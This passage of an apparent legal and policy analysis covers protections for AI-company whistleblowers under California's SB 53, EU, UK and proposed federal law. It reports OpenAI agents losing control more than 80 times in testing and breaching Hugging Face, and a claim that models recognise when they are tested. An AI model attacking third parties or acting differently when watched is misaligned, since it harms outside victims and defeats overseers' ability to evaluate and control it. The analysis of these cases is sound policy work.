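The tester's report concerns a danger, so officials may agree with it and still have no obvious way to intervene. LawAI writes that OES lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act without a legal violation. Ganz and Koch suggest that OES could use its power to specify what companies' risk assessments must contain, which would let officials demand the results of particular tests. But the final text of the Act does not expressly give OES this power. It lets OES set up a mechanism for receiving the summaries, and large developers decide how to assess their own risks.

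A lawsuit may show that the Attorney General can do more than LawAI expected. On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Both are older than SB 53, and neither claim requires a violation of it.

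Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The fines alone would hardly trouble OpenAI. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the fines would total $400,000. They could be far larger if the court counted every misled customer separately. The orders and the surrender of profits would probably matter more to the company.

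OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, according to Xinhua. If the complaint is right, the public did not know about two-thirds of them, approximately, though some of the company's staff must have. The state learned the larger number only after it began investigating a breach that had already made international news.

That timing makes the lawsuit a limited guide to cases like the tester's. Bonta sued almost four months after OpenAI announced the breach, when he could point to a victim and a long technical record. If the tester reports before release, the product has not yet harmed anyone, and a judge may be unwilling to call it a public nuisance because one employee predicts misuse. The Attorney General could still ask the company to explain its safeguards. The company might then delay the release because it knows the state is watching, but it would not have to.

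### Whether officials would understand the report

Many insiders seem to expect little from the government. Ganz and Koch cite a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative in which frontier company employees rated how confident they were that the government would understand and act on their concerns. Every respondent chose "Not Confident At All" or "Not Very Confident".

Ganz and Koch don't give the sample size, which matters a great deal when a result is unanimous. If the Initiative had asked ten randomly chosen employees and none were confident, up to 26% of all employees could still be confident, by the usual 95% statistical standard. With 100 respondents, the limit would be 3%. A whistleblower group is also unlikely to reach a random sample. The question doesn't distinguish employees who think officials know too little from those who think officials are unwilling to confront a powerful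 company, and hiring specialists would address only the first concern. The survey also predates the state's lawsuit against OpenAI, which may have changed some minds.

Ganz and Koch note that the California Attorney General's office was looking for an AI expert. In February 2026, Attorney General Bonta told Reuters that he was expanding in-house expertise through an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program" (The Standard, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*). The problems he mentioned were sexually explicit images and chatbots that harm young people. Lawyers who are good at those cases would still need help to judge whether a model's advice on growing a pathogen goes beyond what is in textbooks.

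In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53. Scott Singer was the lead writer. The guide argues that companies should design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and that government bodies should check their claims. It concludes that California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. According to the guide, how the state triages this information is one of the early choices that will shape how it manages risk for years.

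Officials will also need to triage employees' reports, which are harder to rank than accident reports because the harm usually has not happened yet. The Carnegie report somewhat overstates SB 53 when it describes the Act as empowering the government to verify companies' claims, since the Act gives OES no independent access to their test data. Michael Chen, one of the report's writers, has since joined OES, which should help a little.

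From January 2027, the Attorney General and OES must each send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised totals. The Attorney General's will cover reports from covered employees, and OES's will cover critical safety incidents. Each office needs to count only the reports it has reviewed. If 30 covered employees wrote to the Attorney General and staff reviewed four of the reports, the published figure could be four. Legislators would learn more if they also required the number of reports received, the typical time to a first reply, and the number that led to an investigation.

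The Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the Act's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covered. According to a later analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments removed this power, so changing which developers are covered now requires a new statute.

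### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which sets safety rules for frontier developers, leaves whistleblowing to the state's existing law, according to the San Francisco Public Press. That law, section 740 of the Labor Code, has a broader danger test than SB 53 and defines more clearly who can receive a report. Its definition of a "public body" includes Congress, state legislatures and their members, as well as regulators and law enforcement, so a tester in New York could report her pathogen result to a senator.

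Unlike SB 53, Section 740 requires an employee to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body. She can skip this step if there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety, or if she reasonably believes that her supervisor already knows about the problem and will not fix it. These exceptions are sensible, but she has to judge correctly whether one applies, and the company may later argue that she was wrong.

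The whistleblower provision in Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, is an internal reporting process like the one in SB 53. Employees who report to the government can use the state's general Whistleblower Act, which covers good-faith reports of danger. An Illinois employee with an ordinary job title may therefore be better protected than most of her colleagues in San Francisco when she warns officials about a danger that breaks no law.

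### The European route

The EU's AI Act applies the EU Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. Under the European Commission's timetable, this protection from retaliation began on August 2, 2026. Before then, someone who reported a breach of the AI Act was protected only if the report also concerned another law the directive covered, such as product safety or data protection law.

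The directive's restriction to breaches matters less than it would in California, because the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". If the tester worked in Paris and reported that her company was about to release a model without adequately reducing a serious biological risk, she would be reporting a suspected breach. SB 53 would require the same company only to follow the framework it had written. The AI Act also covers models trained with less computation, because it presumes that a model carries systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

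The tester could report to the responsible national authority or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. She would not have to tell her employer first. National authorities must normally acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. They generally need her explicit consent to reveal her identity to anyone except the staff who handle reports. They can reveal it without her consent if the law requires this for an investigation or court case, but they must normally warn her first.

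The deadlines bind national authorities and not the Commission, though the directive does protect people who report to EU bodies. The AI Office opened its own reporting tool in November 2025. It encrypts reports, accepts them in any official EU language, and gives senders a secure inbox where officials can ask them questions and tell them what is being done, even if they are anonymous. A technical report is often of little use if officials can't ask the sender about it, but SB 53 does not require the Attorney General to offer a similar tool.

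Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might take their concerns to Europe if they can't find an expert office at home. An engineer in San Francisco who sent confidential test results to Brussels might find a more competent reader, but she might also lose most of her legal protection in the United States. SB 53 lists no foreign authority among its protected recipients, and the immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act covers disclosures to US federal, state and local officials.

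### Proposals in Congress

Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with two other Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and three Democrats, Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. The U.S. Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions.

The bill would remove the doubt about reports to Congress by protecting those made to any member or committee. It would also protect reports to federal regulators, law enforcement and the US Attorney General, as well as reports to managers and to colleagues with the authority to deal with the problem. The nearly identical amendment to the defence bill offers a faster route than a separate bill, because Congress passes a defence bill every year. But an amendment becomes law only if it is in the final version that both chambers approve, and this one was still a proposal in August.

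Neither proposal creates an office to receive the reports. An employee could go to an "appropriate regulatory official" and find that nobody in the federal government is responsible for her concern. She would at least be protected if she tried several agencies. A legislator who adopted the bill's list could solve this by naming one agency as the default recipient and giving it staff.

Federal action could also weaken state laws. According to the San Francisco Public Press, President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025 that directs the US Attorney General to sue to overturn state AI regulations. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, but Congress can override one, and SB 53 expressly doesn't apply where federal law preempts it.

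If Congress preempted state rules on AI, employees could lose the protection for reports of catastrophic risk, and the duties that SB 53 created for developers, such as the ban on misleading safety statements, could end. Section 1102.5 would survive as a general employment law, but employees would have far fewer violations to report under it. Exempting state whistleblower laws from preemption would not solve this unless Congress also kept the safety duties or replaced them with federal ones.

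### What a nuclear regulator does with a warning

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the country's nuclear power plants and has handled warnings from their workers for decades. It has nearly 3,000 staff and has long stationed at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant. An engineer with a concern can talk to an inspector who knows the equipment, or call a safety hotline. The NRC received several hundred such reports a year during the 2010s.

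When an engineer at a nuclear plant reports a concern to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency calls the report an allegation. Allegations can cover "impropriety or inadequacy" in the activities the NRC regulates, so the engineer doesn't have to identify a broken rule. A board of NRC staff decides how to look into the allegation, and the agency aims to write to the engineer within about 30 days. It later sends another letter explaining what it found. If the plant is unsafe, the NRC can order changes or suspend the licence.

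For a long time, this expertise did not help George Galatis, an engineer at the company that ran the Millstone plant in Connecticut. In 1992 he realised that the company was moving all of a reactor's hot fuel into a storage pool at once, sometimes only 65 hours after shutdown instead of the required 250. He spent about two years trying to get the company to deal with the problem before he went to the NRC. The agency's inspector general later found that NRC staff had known about the practice for years and had not treated it as a violation.

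TIME put the story on its cover in March 1996. By the end of that month all three of Millstone's reactors were out of service, and the NRC required a vote of its commissioners before any could restart. One restarted in 1998, another in 1999, and the third never did. In 1997 the NRC fined the company $2.1 million. Keeping the plant closed was clearly a stronger sanction than the fine, but the agency used it only after Galatis had become famous. Regulatory staff who work closely with an industry can get used to its habits, and that could happen just as easily to government AI specialists who expect to work for a developer one day.

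An office that receives warnings about frontier models needs some of what the NRC has:

- Expertise: staff who can repeat a dangerous test or arrange for someone else to do it. One AI specialist can't cover biology, hacking and loss of control.
- Secure intake: a way to question anonymous reporters, and clear advice against contacting the office from a company laptop.
- Power to investigate: the right to demand documents and access to a model because of a credible danger, without first alleging a violation.
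- Power to act: at a minimum, the right to make a developer answer the concern in writing or pay for an independent test before release.
- A duty to reply: a deadline for the first response, and a much shorter one when a release is close.

The power to act is the hardest of these to get through a legislature. The NRC can stop a nuclear plant from running by withholding its licence, but a frontier developer in California needs no licence to train or release a model. Companies would reasonably object if one employee's mistaken report could delay a product worth billions of dollars.

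A legislator could answer much of that objection by letting officials ask a judge for a short delay, perhaps two weeks, when they have credible evidence of a severe danger and the company has refused an independent test. If the tester reported ten days before release, the office would have to read her report, question her and get to court in that time, so the NRC's 30-day target for its first letter would be too slow.

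## Telling journalists or the public

Suppose the Attorney General's office still hasn't replied to the biosecurity tester and the release is two days away. She could call a journalist, and a story about a model that gives expert help with a pathogen might make the company hesitate. But neither SB 53 nor the bill before Congress would clearly stop the company from firing her for making that call.

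### What SB 53 and the federal proposals leave out

In the text published by AGORA, SB 53 protects covered employees only when they report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Section 1102.5 adds other public bodies but not the press. Although neither law forbids employees from talking to a journalist, they don't stop an employer from punishing them for it.

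LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent. In that case, the law requires the company to alert an authority within 24 hours but not to warn the people at risk, and an employee has no protected way to warn them herself.

Writing to the Attorney General first doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the tester sends her letter on Monday and gives a newspaper interview on Friday, and the company dismisses her a week later. SB 53 protects the letter, so the company will say it dismissed her for the interview. It would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her even without the letter. That standard is demanding, but a written media policy and a published interview would help the company considerably in meeting it.

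The U.S. Senate text of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act also omits journalists and the public. The amendment to the defence bill uses nearly the same text. Gitau and colleagues call the whistleblower bill "entirely silent" on when someone may go public. The bill prevents contracts from waiving the rights it creates, but those rights don't include speaking to the press, so a confidentiality agreement would still cover an interview.

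### How American courts treat disclosures to the press

Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann audited the computer controls behind Boeing's financial reports. They complained internally and then spoke to a reporter at the Seattle Post-Intelligencer, which published an article about the problems in 2007. Boeing dismissed them for breaking its rules on releasing information to the media.

The two auditors sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. The Act also protects employees who cause information to be provided to one of these recipients. The auditors argued that talking to a newspaper could qualify, since officials read newspapers. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, rejected this argument in *Tides v. Boeing* (2011). The court reasoned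 that if a leak counted whenever an official might read about it, Congress would have had no reason to list recipients. It added that Congress could have named the media, or could have protected "any disclosure", as it had for federal employees.

California courts interpreting SB 53 wouldn't have to follow this reasoning, but they would probably find it persuasive. The text of SB 53 also gives an employee's argument less support, because it doesn't mention causing information to reach an official.

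Under a more loosely worded statute, however, a federal court in Kansas protected an employee who had talked to a newspaper about workplace hazards (*Donovan v. R.D. Andersen Construction*, 1982). The workplace safety statute protects people who cause official proceedings to begin, and the court accepted that talking to the press could do so.

In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation covers only people who meet its definition of a whistleblower, which requires a report to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at a property company, had told only senior managers about suspected violations of securities law, and the company dismissed him. He sued under Dodd-Frank, which offers double back pay, and pointed to a clause that seemed to protect internal reports. The Court ruled that he had to meet the definition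 first. He had also missed the deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint. An employee who has told only a newspaper would fail the Dodd-Frank definition too.

Federal employees have much more freedom. In July 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) warned its air marshals, the armed officers who guard flights, about a possible hijacking plot. Days later it cancelled their overnight missions to save money on hotels. Robert MacLean, one of the marshals, complained to a supervisor and then to the inspector general's office, and both told him nothing could be done. He then told an MSNBC reporter about the cancellations. Members of Congress protested, and the TSA reversed its decision within 24 hours. When it later learned that MacLean was the source, it fired him for disclosing sensitive security information.

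The Whistleblower Protection Act covers "any disclosure" by a federal employee that meets its tests, unless a law specifically prohibits the disclosure or an executive order requires secrecy for defence or foreign affairs. The government said that TSA regulations prohibited MacLean's disclosure. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court held 7–2 that a regulation was not enough, because "law" in this part of the Act meant a statute. The government warned that the ruling would endanger passengers. Chief Justice Roberts replied that this was a problem for Congress or the President to fix.

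The Boeing auditors lost and MacLean won because Congress drafted the two statutes differently. Sarbanes-Oxley protects disclosures only to the recipients it names, while the Whistleblower Protection Act protects disclosures to anyone unless they reveal certain secrets. Teresa Chambers, the police chief who told the Washington Post about accidents on a parkway, got her job back under the Whistleblower Protection Act. Gitau and colleagues describe protection for employees who go directly to the public as unprecedented in the United States, which is true of most private-sector law but overlooks federal employees. Legislators who want to extend this protection to AI workers therefore have an American model to copy.

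### Why the First Amendment does not restrain the company

The First Amendment restricts only the government, so an engineer whose private employer fires her for giving an interview has no constitutional claim against the company, however important the subject. MacLean did work for the government, but even he won under a statute rather than the First Amendment.

The Constitution protects a newspaper that publishes leaked information more than it protects the source. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded phone call because the subject was of public concern and he had played no part in the recording. A newspaper that publishes a leaked test result may therefore be safe while the person who leaked it loses her job and faces a trade-secret lawsuit.

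Some state laws go further. Connecticut lets private-sector employees sue an employer that punishes them for certain speech the First Amendment protects from the government. California protects employees' political activity, which could help an engineer who campaigns for a pause in AI development, but probably not one who hands confidential results to a reporter.

European human rights law gives sources themselves more protection. A Luxembourg court fined Raphaël Halet, an employee of the accounting firm PwC, €1,000 for giving a journalist tax documents about large companies. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the public interest in the documents outweighed the harm to PwC and its clients, and that the fine violated his freedom of expression. The tax arrangements the documents revealed were lawful, so the case is useful to anyone who wants to expose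 dangerous conduct that is legal.

### When Article 15 lets an employee go public

The EU Whistleblower Directive has a specific rule on public disclosure in Article 15. It protects someone who goes public about a breach of the EU laws it covers if she meets one of these conditions:

- She reported to an authority, with or without telling her employer first, and nobody took appropriate action within the directive's deadlines.
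- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, as in an emergency or where the damage could be irreversible.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation, or that the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach effectively because of the particular circumstances of the case.

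Suppose the tester works in Paris, suspects a breach of the EU's AI Act, and makes her first report on January 5. The company plans to release the model on January 15. Companies and authorities both have seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give feedback, but only an authority can extend the three months to six. The table assumes that everyone uses all the time available and that the authority's feedback period, like the company's, starts when it acknowledges the report.

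| Step | Company first, then authority | Straight to the authority |
|---|---|---|
| First report | January 5 | January 5 |
| Company must acknowledge it | January 12 | |
| Company must give feedback | April 12 | |
| Report to the authority | April 12 | January 5 |
| Authority must acknowledge it | April 19 | January 12 |
| Authority must give feedback | July 19 | April 12 |
| Authority must give feedback, if it needs six months | October 19 | July 12 |
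| Total wait | 195 or 287 days | 97 or 188 days |

David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 launches during three and a half years at OpenAI, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). That averages one launch every three and a half months, which gives a rough idea of how quickly models appear. The launches probably weren't evenly spaced, and different products may have overlapped.

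At that pace, a company that released the tester's model on January 15 would release its next model around May 1 and another in mid-August. If she goes to the company first, she could speak publicly on July 19, after the first of those releases. If the authority takes six months, she could not speak publicly until after the second. If she goes straight to the authority, she could speak publicly by April 12, before the next release but almost three months after the one that worried her.

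These are also the earliest possible dates. If the authority opens a serious investigation in March, a court may well consider that appropriate action, and she would have to keep waiting. If it tells her in February that it will do nothing, Article 15 doesn't make clear whether she may speak at once or must wait for the deadline to pass. The ordinary route works for reporting a polluter or a dishonest bank whose wrongdoing will still be going on in the autumn, but an employee who wants to warn the public before a model is released would have to rely on the exceptions.

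### The exceptions for emergencies and hopeless reports

The tester has a good argument under the emergency exception, because Article 15 mentions irreversible damage. If the company publishes the model's weights, it can't get them back once people have downloaded them. If it offers the model only through its own servers, it can switch the model off later, but it can't take back instructions that a customer has already copied. But while the release is imminent, an attack might be a year away or might never happen, so a court would have to decide whether an imminent release creates an imminent danger.

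General pessimism isn't enough to qualify for the exception for hopeless reports. The directive gives the examples of an authority that is colluding with the wrongdoer and evidence that someone may destroy. These are only examples, so an authority that has no power to act, or has nobody able to understand the report, might also qualify. The tester would struggle to make either argument about the EU's AI Office, which has technical staff and can fine developers. If California had the same exception, she could argue that the Attorney General has no clear mandate when a company has broken no law.

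Under Article 21 of the directive, an employee who meets the conditions also isn't liable for disclosing information, including company secrets, if she had reasonable grounds to believe that this was necessary to reveal the breach. She could tell a newspaper that the model had given expert help with a pathogen, but she would struggle to argue that disclosing the instructions was necessary.

### The British rules

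The UK's Employment Rights Act 1996 sets no fixed waiting period before a worker can go to the press. Section 43G protects her if she reasonably believes that her information is substantially true, isn't acting for personal gain, and behaves reasonably in all the circumstances. She must also have already told her employer or an official recipient substantially the same thing, or reasonably believe that her employer would punish her for doing so. If no official recipient is responsible for the problem, she can meet this last condition by reasonably believing that her employer would conceal or destroy the evidence.

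Section 43H drops these additional requirements when the problem is exceptionally serious. The problem must actually be that serious, so a worker who overestimates a danger, even reasonably, could lose her protection for that reason alone.

The British law covers dangers that involve no breach of law, which the EU directive generally does not. The worker must reasonably believe her information tends to show that someone's health or safety has been, is being or is "likely to be endangered". In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), a case about a suspected breach of law, an appeal tribunal interpreted "likely" in the same section to mean more probable than not. If tribunals apply that reading to dangers, a worker who warns of a 2% chance that a model helps someone kill thousands of people could go unprotected, much as she might under *Chambers*.

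Tribunals must also consider who received the information. The tester could more easily defend an interview with a specialist reporter who agreed to withhold the details than a post on X. This flexibility also helps with private warnings. Suppose an OpenAI employee had realised in June 2026 that the company's agents were about to attack Hugging Face. SB 53 would not have protected her for warning Hugging Face, because it was neither her employer nor a government body. Article 15 might not have protected her either, because it covers public disclosures. A British tribunal, however, could ask whether it was reasonable to warn the likely victim.

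The drawback of this approach is that the tester would have to act in January without knowing what a tribunal would consider reasonable a year or two later.

### The case for leaving the press out

A company has good reason to fear disclosures to journalists, who owe it no duty of secrecy. If a newspaper prints the details of a training method, competitors can read them, and the method stops being a trade secret. An official who receives the same details can keep them confidential.

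Some technical details are dangerous to disclose. When California's legislature exempted employees' reports from the public records law, it explained that the reports might contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". The tester's best evidence may be a conversation in which the model explains how to grow a pathogen. Even if the tester left out the instructions, an attacker could learn from the account which model to try and which safeguard to defeat.

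Mistakes are also harder to correct once they are published. If the tester has misread a result, the Attorney General's staff can check it and close the file. A newspaper can print a correction, but many people who saw the story will never see the correction. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), so a false report about either could also cost investors a lot of money.

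Finally, legislators may want employees to report to people who can investigate or act. A regulator can demand documents and question witnesses, and a company can stop a release, while a reporter usually has only what the source provides. Employees might bypass regulators and their companies if talking to the press were equally safe. Few seem to do so now, but that may be because American law gives them little protection when they do.

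These objections don't justify excluding the press in every case. A statute can address the worries about secrets and dangerous details by limiting what employees may reveal. It can address mistakes by requiring employees to reasonably believe what they disclose, and skipped channels by requiring them to report to officials first.

### The case for a conditional right

Official channels fail even in industries with experienced regulators. At Millstone, the nuclear regulator acted firmly only after George Galatis's story reached the cover of TIME, and the TSA restored the air marshals' missions only after MacLean called a reporter. These cases show that publicity can work after official channels have failed, but they are famous successes, so they don't show how often it does.

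AI makes this kind of failure more likely because no agency has clear responsibility for many of the risks. An agency may also have a conflict of interest. If the Defense Department is waiting for a model, its officials may not welcome a report that could delay it.

People can sometimes protect themselves from a danger if they know about it. A hospital that learns of a model's hacking ability can strengthen its network security, and other developers can check their own models for the same problem. The possibility of publicity also gives officials and companies a reason to answer a report on time.

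Gitau and colleagues, in their proposals for AIWI and CARMA, present public disclosure as an alternative to heavier regulation. In their view, companies could innovate without burdensome rules on managing risk, and insiders would alert the public if a danger arose. But a newspaper can't order a company to withdraw a model, and some dangers would still need a regulator with that power. The argument is stronger as a reason to protect insiders until such a regulator exists.

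### Testing the AIWI and CARMA proposal

A proposed amendment to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect people who make public disclosures if they have already reported internally or externally and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable period. It would also protect them if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health, or that a report would be futile or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence. It would not protect disclosures of classified information.

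The tester would probably qualify two days before the release. She has reported to the Attorney General, and eight days without a reply may be unreasonable when the release was only ten days away. A court might disagree, because officials need time to understand a biological test. She could also rely on the danger, but she would again have to argue that an imminent release makes the danger imminent.

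An OpenAI employee who objected when on-call staff let the ExploitGym evaluation continue could also have a good claim, because she would have raised the problem with people who could stop the evaluation and they would have refused. But the amendment accepts either an internal or an external report, so she could go from her manager to a newspaper without telling any official. Article 15 is a better rule because it requires a report to an authority first, unless an exception applies, which gives officials a chance to act on the warning.

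The third situation is far too broad. An engineer who has reported nothing could say that a report would be futile and cite AIWI's survey of insiders' confidence in the government, or Beri and Baker's figures on retaliation. If general evidence like this made her belief reasonable, hardly anyone would have to report before calling a journalist. Article 15 partly avoids this problem by tying the exception to the particular circumstances of the case.

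More seriously, the amendment excludes only classified information from protection. An employee who met one of the conditions could publish the pathogen instructions and argue that the law protected her, because a private company's test results are not normally classified. The bill protects only "lawful" acts, which might exclude a disclosure that broke trade secret law. But an employer could also use that word against a careful employee who revealed only that the danger existed.

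Legislators could keep the basic idea and tighten it:

1. Require a report to a government body first, unless the employee can point to facts about her own case that make this dangerous or useless.
2. Let her speak after a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, or 48 hours before a planned release if that comes sooner. Officials who had obtained a delay or started an independent test would have acted, so she would have to wait.
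3. Protect only what the public needs to know to understand the danger, and exclude model weights and instructions that would help an attacker.
4. Extend the federal trade-secret immunity, which doesn't cover journalists, to disclosures that meet these conditions.

The second rule would let the tester speak on January 13, two days before the release. The Attorney General's office would have had only eight days, but it could pause the waiting period by taking her warning seriously. Companies would object that an employee could pressure them by reporting just before every launch. A minimum wait of a week would prevent most of that, with an exception for anyone who has just discovered the problem.

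### What insiders do instead

Without a protected way to go public, many insiders presumably say nothing, though nobody can count them. Others leak documents to journalists anonymously, but a company that controls the computers can often find out who opened the documents, and none of the AI laws would protect a source identified this way.

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed the allegation. Joshua Achiam, who had left the company in July, replied that safety researchers shouldn't have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but that the kind of information these three had mishandled mattered a great deal. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相*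 (2026) quotes both statements. Achiam is right, because without that detail outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI punished a careless breach or a justified warning.

The third option is to resign and speak in general terms. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked on the main training stage of new models, did this on September 8, 2026, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported more than 115 million views the next day. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development.

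Coxon could describe his colleagues' beliefs and his own fears. He said people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and he told Mills that models now routinely recognise when someone is testing them. He published no internal documents and described no hidden incident. Mills's headline calls him a whistleblower, but he told her he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He worried about what the pressure to race would lead to.

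Stronger whistleblower laws would have made little difference to this warning. It concerned the whole industry rather than a particular model or violation, and would probably fail even a generous legal test for danger. If Anthropic had dismissed him for the posts, SB 53 would not have protected him, because he was addressing the public and was probably not a covered employee. Trade secret law would still have applied if he had published confidential test results or training methods after leaving.

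Coxon also gave up money for his independence, telling Mills that he had been at Anthropic for four months, two short of the six he needed for his first equity to vest. He still held equity in OpenAI, so criticizing that company went against his financial interest. Some readers had less sympathy for people who resign after making a fortune, and 凤凰网 reports a suggestion that everyone who quits an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how much equity they hold. Disclosure would help readers judge a speaker's motives, but not the accuracy of the warning.

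Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said much the same thing without resigning. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. So at least some senior staff at Anthropic feel able to express extreme pessimism in public. But an employee with evidence about a specific model can't make her point without revealing confidential company information.

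David Robinson probably had more of that kind of evidence. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, and 凤凰网 reports that he led the drafting of the company's current safety framework. On October 3, 2026, he announced his resignation in an essay in The Atlantic. He argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing products and fixing problems afterwards "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. He urged AI companies to operate more like nuclear power plants, according to Bloomberg's report of the essay, which Deccan Chronicle carried as *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026).

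His main example was the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI had already made public. The published accounts of his essay don't mention a specific launch that went ahead despite a bad test result, or a specific manager who overruled the safety team. Readers can't tell whether he knew of no such case or kept quiet because of his contract or his own sense of duty. OpenAI was able to answer this general criticism by saying that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

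SB 53 would have given Robinson a way to be more specific while he still worked there. Someone who writes the safety reports is very likely a covered employee, and if one of the reports had misled the public about a catastrophic risk, he could have taken the evidence to the Attorney General. SB 53 would not have protected him if he had given the same evidence to The Atlantic, even if he had first reported it to the state and waited months for an answer.

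## Telling outside evaluators and watchdog groups

An employee who doesn't want her evidence published could take it to an independent evaluator instead of a newspaper. SecureBio, for example, specialises in biological risks and already evaluates Anthropic's models. Its scientists would probably understand the biosecurity tester's pathogen result sooner than the Attorney General's staff, and they have good reason to keep it confidential. But if she gave it to them without her company's permission, American whistleblower law would protect her no better than if she had given it to a reporter.

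### Why evaluators fit neither channel

A report to an evaluator is neither internal nor a report to government, because the evaluator's staff don't work for the developer and have no public authority. They can't demand documents, impose fines or stop a release. They depend on an agreement with the developer, but the developer may show them more confidential information than any official has seen.

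METR, a nonprofit that studies whether people could lose control of AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement (METR, 2026). OpenAI gave METR access to the finished model, a "railfree" version, and the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication.

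An employee who sent METR a document that OpenAI had cleared for the evaluation would have been doing her job, but sending an uncleared document about the same test might have breached her contract, even though METR had also promised secrecy.

### What lawyers and support groups can receive

A lawyer is a much safer person for an employee to tell than an outside evaluator or watchdog group. Legal privilege generally prevents a court from forcing the employee or the lawyer to reveal what the employee said when asking for legal advice. The federal trade-secret immunity also covers what the employee tells a lawyer in confidence solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

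Support groups help insiders decide what to do. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) can put an insider's questions to independent experts. Psst, another nonprofit, offers tech workers an encrypted "safe" for their concerns and looks for others who have raised the same problem. Neither group is a regulator or normally has a developer's permission to see its secrets.

An insider can safely ask an outside evaluator or watchdog group which agency handles biological risks, or how other companies treat a certain kind of test result. If she sends the result itself, she may breach her contract. The group could also face a trade-secret claim if it knew, or should have known, that she had promised to keep the information secret. Some groups can put her in touch with a lawyer, but attorney-client privilege depends on her seeking legal advice from that lawyer, so it is safer for her to confirm that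 she is doing so before she sends anything.

| Recipient | What a California employee can give them | Does whistleblower law protect her job? |
|---|---|---|
| Her own lawyer | Facts needed for legal advice, and trade secrets on the conditions above | Not expressly |
| Support group | Public information and general questions | No |
| Independent evaluator | Whatever the developer has authorised | No |
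| Attorney General | Evidence of a violation or, if she is a covered employee, of a catastrophic risk | Yes |

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around October 1, 2026. A spokesperson said they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The company later said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

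NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. That suggests the work with the evaluator was part of the complaint. But in its answers to Forlini's questions for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), the company did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face breach.

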